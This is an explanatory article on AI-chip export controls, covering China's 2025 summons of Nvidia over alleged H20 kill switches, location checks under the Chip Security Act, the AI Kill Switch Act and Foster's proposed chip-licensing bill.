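On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia had designed this less powerful AI chip to comply with American export limits and sold it mainly in China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely shutting down chips as mature. It told Nvidia to submit an explanation and supporting documents.

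The regulator did not publish a test of an H20, suspicious firmware or any other technical proof. The original text of the Chip Security Act required a study of ways to modify smuggled chips, which was good evidence of what some people in Washington wanted. But the bill had not passed and would have applied to future exports, so it was not evidence that the H20 already contained a tracker or an off-switch.

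In a statement published a few days later, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that any such functions existed and argued that they never should. The denial is plausible, because a hidden switch would have put Nvidia's business everywhere at risk for little benefit. But buyers could not fully confirm it, because much of the firmware on Nvidia's chips is closed. Even by examining the chips, Chinese engineers could hardly have proved that there was no switch, though they might have found one if it existed.

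The Chip Security Act's clause about kill switches was written two weeks before the summons. Beijing would have had a weaker argument if the clause had been published prominently. Chinese officials would still have worried, because Foster said in May 2025 that he wanted chips that would not start without a proper export licence.

It is difficult to show that the allegations reduced Chinese purchases. Washington had restricted H20 exports in April 2025, forcing Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion, and had only agreed in July to let sales resume. In August, Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the chip. By August 2026, Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was close to zero, according to The Standard. In the three months to October, it still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips, but it stopped selling the licensed H200, the most advanced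 chip it could lawfully ship to China.

American export rules, Chinese security fears and Beijing's wish to support its own chip makers could each explain part of this. Beijing may also have used the kill switch allegation to justify a policy it wanted anyway. Many Chinese companies apparently did not find the allegation decisive, since they kept renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres and smugglers still found buyers in China.

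### Is every control a backdoor?

In security, a backdoor usually means hidden or undocumented access. A location check that the manufacturer announces, documents and opens to inspection does not fit this definition. If the check only signs a timed reply, it gives nobody access to the owner's data and can't stop the chip. In its statement, Nvidia accepts software that customers know about and control, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes this passage against the company.

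However, Nvidia's distinction depends on the user's consent as well as on openness. A customer who must install Fleet Intelligence to buy chips has less choice than the word "optional" suggested in 2025, although they still know what they are installing. The fact sheet says owners would control the tracking software, but a smuggler with that control could switch it off. Someone would then have to treat the lost signal as a warning and go looking for the chip.

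The fact sheet also understates what the government could learn. It describes companies keeping the location data and contacting the authorities only if something is wrong. But under Huizenga's June text, Commerce may verify the location of exported chips itself and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. A foreign company could reasonably consider that a form of surveillance, even if nobody saw its data or models.

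An off-switch could be equally open. The manufacturer could publish the circuit design, name the holders of the licence-signing keys, and let outside experts examine both. "Backdoor" would be a misleading term for such a switch, because every buyer would know about it. But openness would address only part of Nvidia's objection, because it would not protect against stolen keys or mistakes by the licensing authority. Publishing the design would mainly help outsiders find flaws before attackers did, and let buyers confirm that the switch could not also read their data.

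Nvidia's argument also omits the power its firmware-signing key already gives it. An off-switch that needed signatures from several parties might be harder to abuse than a firmware key held by one company. But the chip would accept both kinds of signature, so a thief would need to steal only the key or keys that served his purpose.

### What foreign buyers would be accepting

A foreign government that buys American chips already depends on Washington for future deliveries. If the chips had an off-switch, it would also depend on Washington to keep using the ones it had already bought. In an unrelated dispute, Washington could then threaten to shut down the chips that run a hospital system or tax office. The threat alone might influence what the government was willing to do, even if it did not expect a shutdown.

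Location checks take much less control away from the owner. If a check fails, the chip keeps working, and the owner has time to explain. But the Chip Security Act would treat foreign owners differently from American ones. The June text does not apply to chips inside the United States, and it allows Commerce to require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, partly to serve foreign-policy objectives. A buyer might wonder whether a mild requirement this year would become stricter after the next disagreement with Washington.

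Buyers who reject any check might get no American chips at all, as the restrictions on Southeast Asia suggest. For an honest company in Malaysia, an inspection or a tracker may be better than an export ban. Governments could make the checks easier to accept by sharing control of them. For example, a local agency could run the servers that measure a chip's location and tell Washington only whether the chip was still in the country. That would not work with a government that was helping smugglers, so Washington would probably offer it only to countries it trusted.

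### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. Despite its name, the bill does not concern chips that stop working by themselves. A shutdown order would be useless against a smuggler in Shenzhen, but it could apply to an American data centre, where the Chip Security Act has no effect.

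One objection to putting a single department in charge of shutdowns is that the secretary of homeland security serves at the president's pleasure and could face pressure to stop a company the president disliked or to spare a friendly one. A judge or an independent panel would be less exposed to that pressure but might take too long if an AI system were already attacking other computers. Congress could let the secretary order a short emergency shutdown and require a court to approve any extension, though a wrongful order could still leave a company's customers without service for several days.

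### Foster's next proposal

Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter chip bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. The bill revives an idea he raised in May 2025, when he acknowledged that the details would need to be discussed with chip makers. Tom's Hardware noted that a licence check would be much harder to build than a location check.

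Foster's proposal could amount to a compulsory dead man's switch, depending on how often a chip had to verify its licence. The Chip Security Act's clause about kill switches would not prevent Congress from adopting the proposal, because the clause governs only how to read that Act and does not limit later laws.
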